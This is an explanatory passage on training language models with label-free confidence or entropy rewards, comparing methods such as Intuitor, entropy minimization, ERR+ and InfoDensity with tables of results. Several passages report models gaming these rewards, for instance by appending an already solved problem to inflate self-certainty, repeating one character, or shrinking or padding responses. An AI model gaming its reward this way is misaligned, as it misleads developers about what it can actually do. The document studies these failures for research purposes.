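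### Self-certainty as the only reward

Using a confidence score as a reward goes further, because training then changes the responses that the score measures. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, did this with a method called Intuitor. They used GRPO but compared the responses to each question by self-certainty instead of correctness:

advantage = (self-certainty − group average) / group standard deviation

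Suppose three responses to a question are all wrong and have self-certainties of 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3. A reward for correct answers would be zero for all three, so the model would learn nothing. With self-certainty as the reward, the third response has a positive advantage of 1.22, so training makes the model more likely to repeat it. Scores of 5, 10 and 15 would give the same advantages, so a trivial difference in confidence has as much effect as a large one.

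This works only if self-certainty can separate right from wrong responses to the same question, which confidence scores generally do poorly. Even so, all six models in the table became more accurate after training on 7,500 competition problems. The table's figures are percentages.

| Model | MATH-500: before | Trained on correct answers | Trained on self-certainty | LiveCodeBench: before | Correct answers | Self-certainty |
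|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In mathematics, using self-certainty as the reward worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers. The paper also emphasizes that self-certainty training transfers better to writing code (LiveCodeBench), but the advantage is large only for the two smallest models.

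Some of the improvement came from learning to follow the prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B often wrote repetitive nonsense in the chat format and solved 0.2% of GSM8K problems. The last two models in the table, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained 4 to 7 points on MATH-500.

The gains also came early. With confidence training, Qwen2.5-3B reached 61.8% on MATH-500 and 81.1% on GSM8K after ten steps, but finished at 61.2% and 79.2%. When training used correct answers instead, it kept improving on MATH-500, from 59.6% to 63.6%. This fits the idea that confidence training mostly strengthens answers the model already prefers, which takes little training.

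Agreement between responses was a better label-free reward for this model. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded responses that matched the most common answer, the model reached 63.6% on MATH-500 and 82.0% on GSM8K. GRPO samples several responses per question anyway, so finding the most common answer adds almost no computation.

### Low entropy as a reward

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, reduce token entropy directly in three ways. They train a model on its own unlabeled responses to lower its entropy, use low entropy as the only reward, or adjust the logits during generation without any training. With the low-entropy reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or outperformed models trained on 60,000 labeled examples with GRPO and with a similar method.

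*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports meaningful improvements within ten training steps, as with self-certainty. Lowering entropy beyond a certain point could harm reasoning, so developers need a set of graded answers to determine when to stop, even though the training itself doesn't require one.

Zhao and colleagues tested several such rewards in longer runs and saw each one fail:

| Reward | Model | Result |
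|---|---|---|
| Low token entropy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Within a few updates, it wrote the same character for every prompt |
| Low token entropy | Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy peaked at about the same level as with self-certainty, then steadily declined |
| Log of the sequence probability | Qwen2.5-3B | Responses became very short and accuracy collapsed |
| Average log-probability | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Responses became too long and accuracy fell |

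The last two failures follow from how length affects each score. The model can raise the sequence probability by writing less, and the average log-probability by adding predictable padding. It can bring token entropy close to its minimum by repeating one character.

The developers of a competing method ran these tests on models with at most 3 billion parameters. The tests show that a good result early in training may not last, but they don't contradict the good results on the 7-billion-parameter model.

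### What delays the collapse

Self-certainty can fail in the same way. In one test, a fixed copy of the original model calculated the reward. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to its answers. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current version of the model calculated the reward.

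Updating the scorer isn't always enough. With the original settings, Qwen2.5-7B began solving unrelated problems after the one in the prompt, and training made this worse. Zhao and colleagues stabilized training with a simpler prompt, a learning rate 30 times lower and 16 responses per question instead of seven. They made these changes together, so it isn't clear which ones mattered. They also give Llama-3.2-3B-Base as an example of a model too weak at mathematics for the method to work.

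GRPO can include a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With self-certainty as the reward, removing this penalty lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy only from 61.2% to 59.8% on MATH-500, but from 15.3% to 8.1% on LiveCodeBench. Testing only on the kind of problem used in training could therefore miss much of the damage.

Another precaution is to leave some questions out of training. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups answers by meaning and rewards low entropy across the groups. It excludes questions with very high entropy, because the model's answers to them are unreliable, and those with very low entropy, because more training could make the model overconfident. Training can still reinforce some confident errors. For example, if the model gives the same wrong answer in six of eight attempts, the entropy is moderate, so the question is kept.

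### Adding entropy to a reward for correct answers

Two methods from 2026 avoid rewarding confident errors by giving the entropy bonus only to correct responses. Both need labeled training data, so they don't show that entropy can replace the labels.

The first is ERR+, which Jiang and colleagues based on their finding that entropy drops more in correct traces. In its first phase, the bonus is proportional to the sum of the drops in token entropy, divided by the logarithm of the trace length. In the second phase, correct responses get a larger reward if they are shorter than other responses to the same question, while wrong ones get no bonus for being short.

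A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 63.0% accuracy on five benchmarks before training, 64.2% after ordinary GRPO and 68.4% after the best of four ERR+ runs. Across the four runs, the averages were 66.1% accuracy and about 15% shorter responses. The order of the phases mattered, since combining them from the start gave only 62.6%.

It isn't clear how the entropy bonus produces this improvement. After the first phase, GSM8K traces averaged 1,612 tokens, with entropy drops that added up to 280.8. The published formula would give a bonus of 0.3 × 280.8 / ln(1,613), or about 11.4, but a cap limits it to 0.5, so nearly every correct trace would get the same reward. In the version that divides by the square root of the length instead, the bonus would also exceed the cap, yet that version reached only 53.3% accuracy. The code may differ from the published formula.

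Jiang and colleagues also tested PEAR, an earlier method that penalizes high average entropy in the reasoning trace. It lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 82.0% to 77.2%. They cite *No Free Lunch* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, for evidence that suppressing high-entropy tokens hurts accuracy. But the harm may depend on the training problems. *InfoDensity* (2026), by Wei, Kim and colleagues, trained the same model with PEAR on harder problems, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 74.0% to 74.6%.

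InfoDensity, the second method, rewards correct traces whose entropy falls early and stays low. At each point in the trace, it takes the highest entropy from there to the end, then averages these values. For entropies of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, the values are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, with an average of 0.55. A trace with entropies of 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 gets a lower reward because every value is 0.8, although both traces have the same average entropy. The method then increases the reward for shorter responses.

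Training with a reward based partly on entropy raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on four benchmarks from 36.5% to 50.8%, while reducing the number of tokens it used by 32%. On most of the newly solved problems, the original model had run out of tokens before answering. The trained model solved them in 2,700 tokens on average, so much of the gain may come from finishing within the token limit. The main comparison doesn't include training on correct answers alone, so it can't show how much the entropy part of the reward contributed.

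Giving no reward for wrong answers doesn't fully prevent collapse either. Wei and colleagues multiplied the reward by exp(−λz), where z is how many standard deviations longer a response is than the average for its question. With λ between 0.01 and 0.1, validation accuracy reached 57% to 60%. With λ = 0.5, responses became extremely short and accuracy fell to about 37%.

The formula explains why a model can gain by giving short responses that are often wrong. Suppose four of five responses are equally long and always correct, and the fifth is shorter. The short response has a z of −2, and the others have a z of 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the short response earns 2.72 times the basic reward when it is correct, and each long one earns 0.78 times. The short response has the higher expected reward if it is correct more than 29% of the time. With λ = 0.05, it would have to be correct more than 88% of the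 time.
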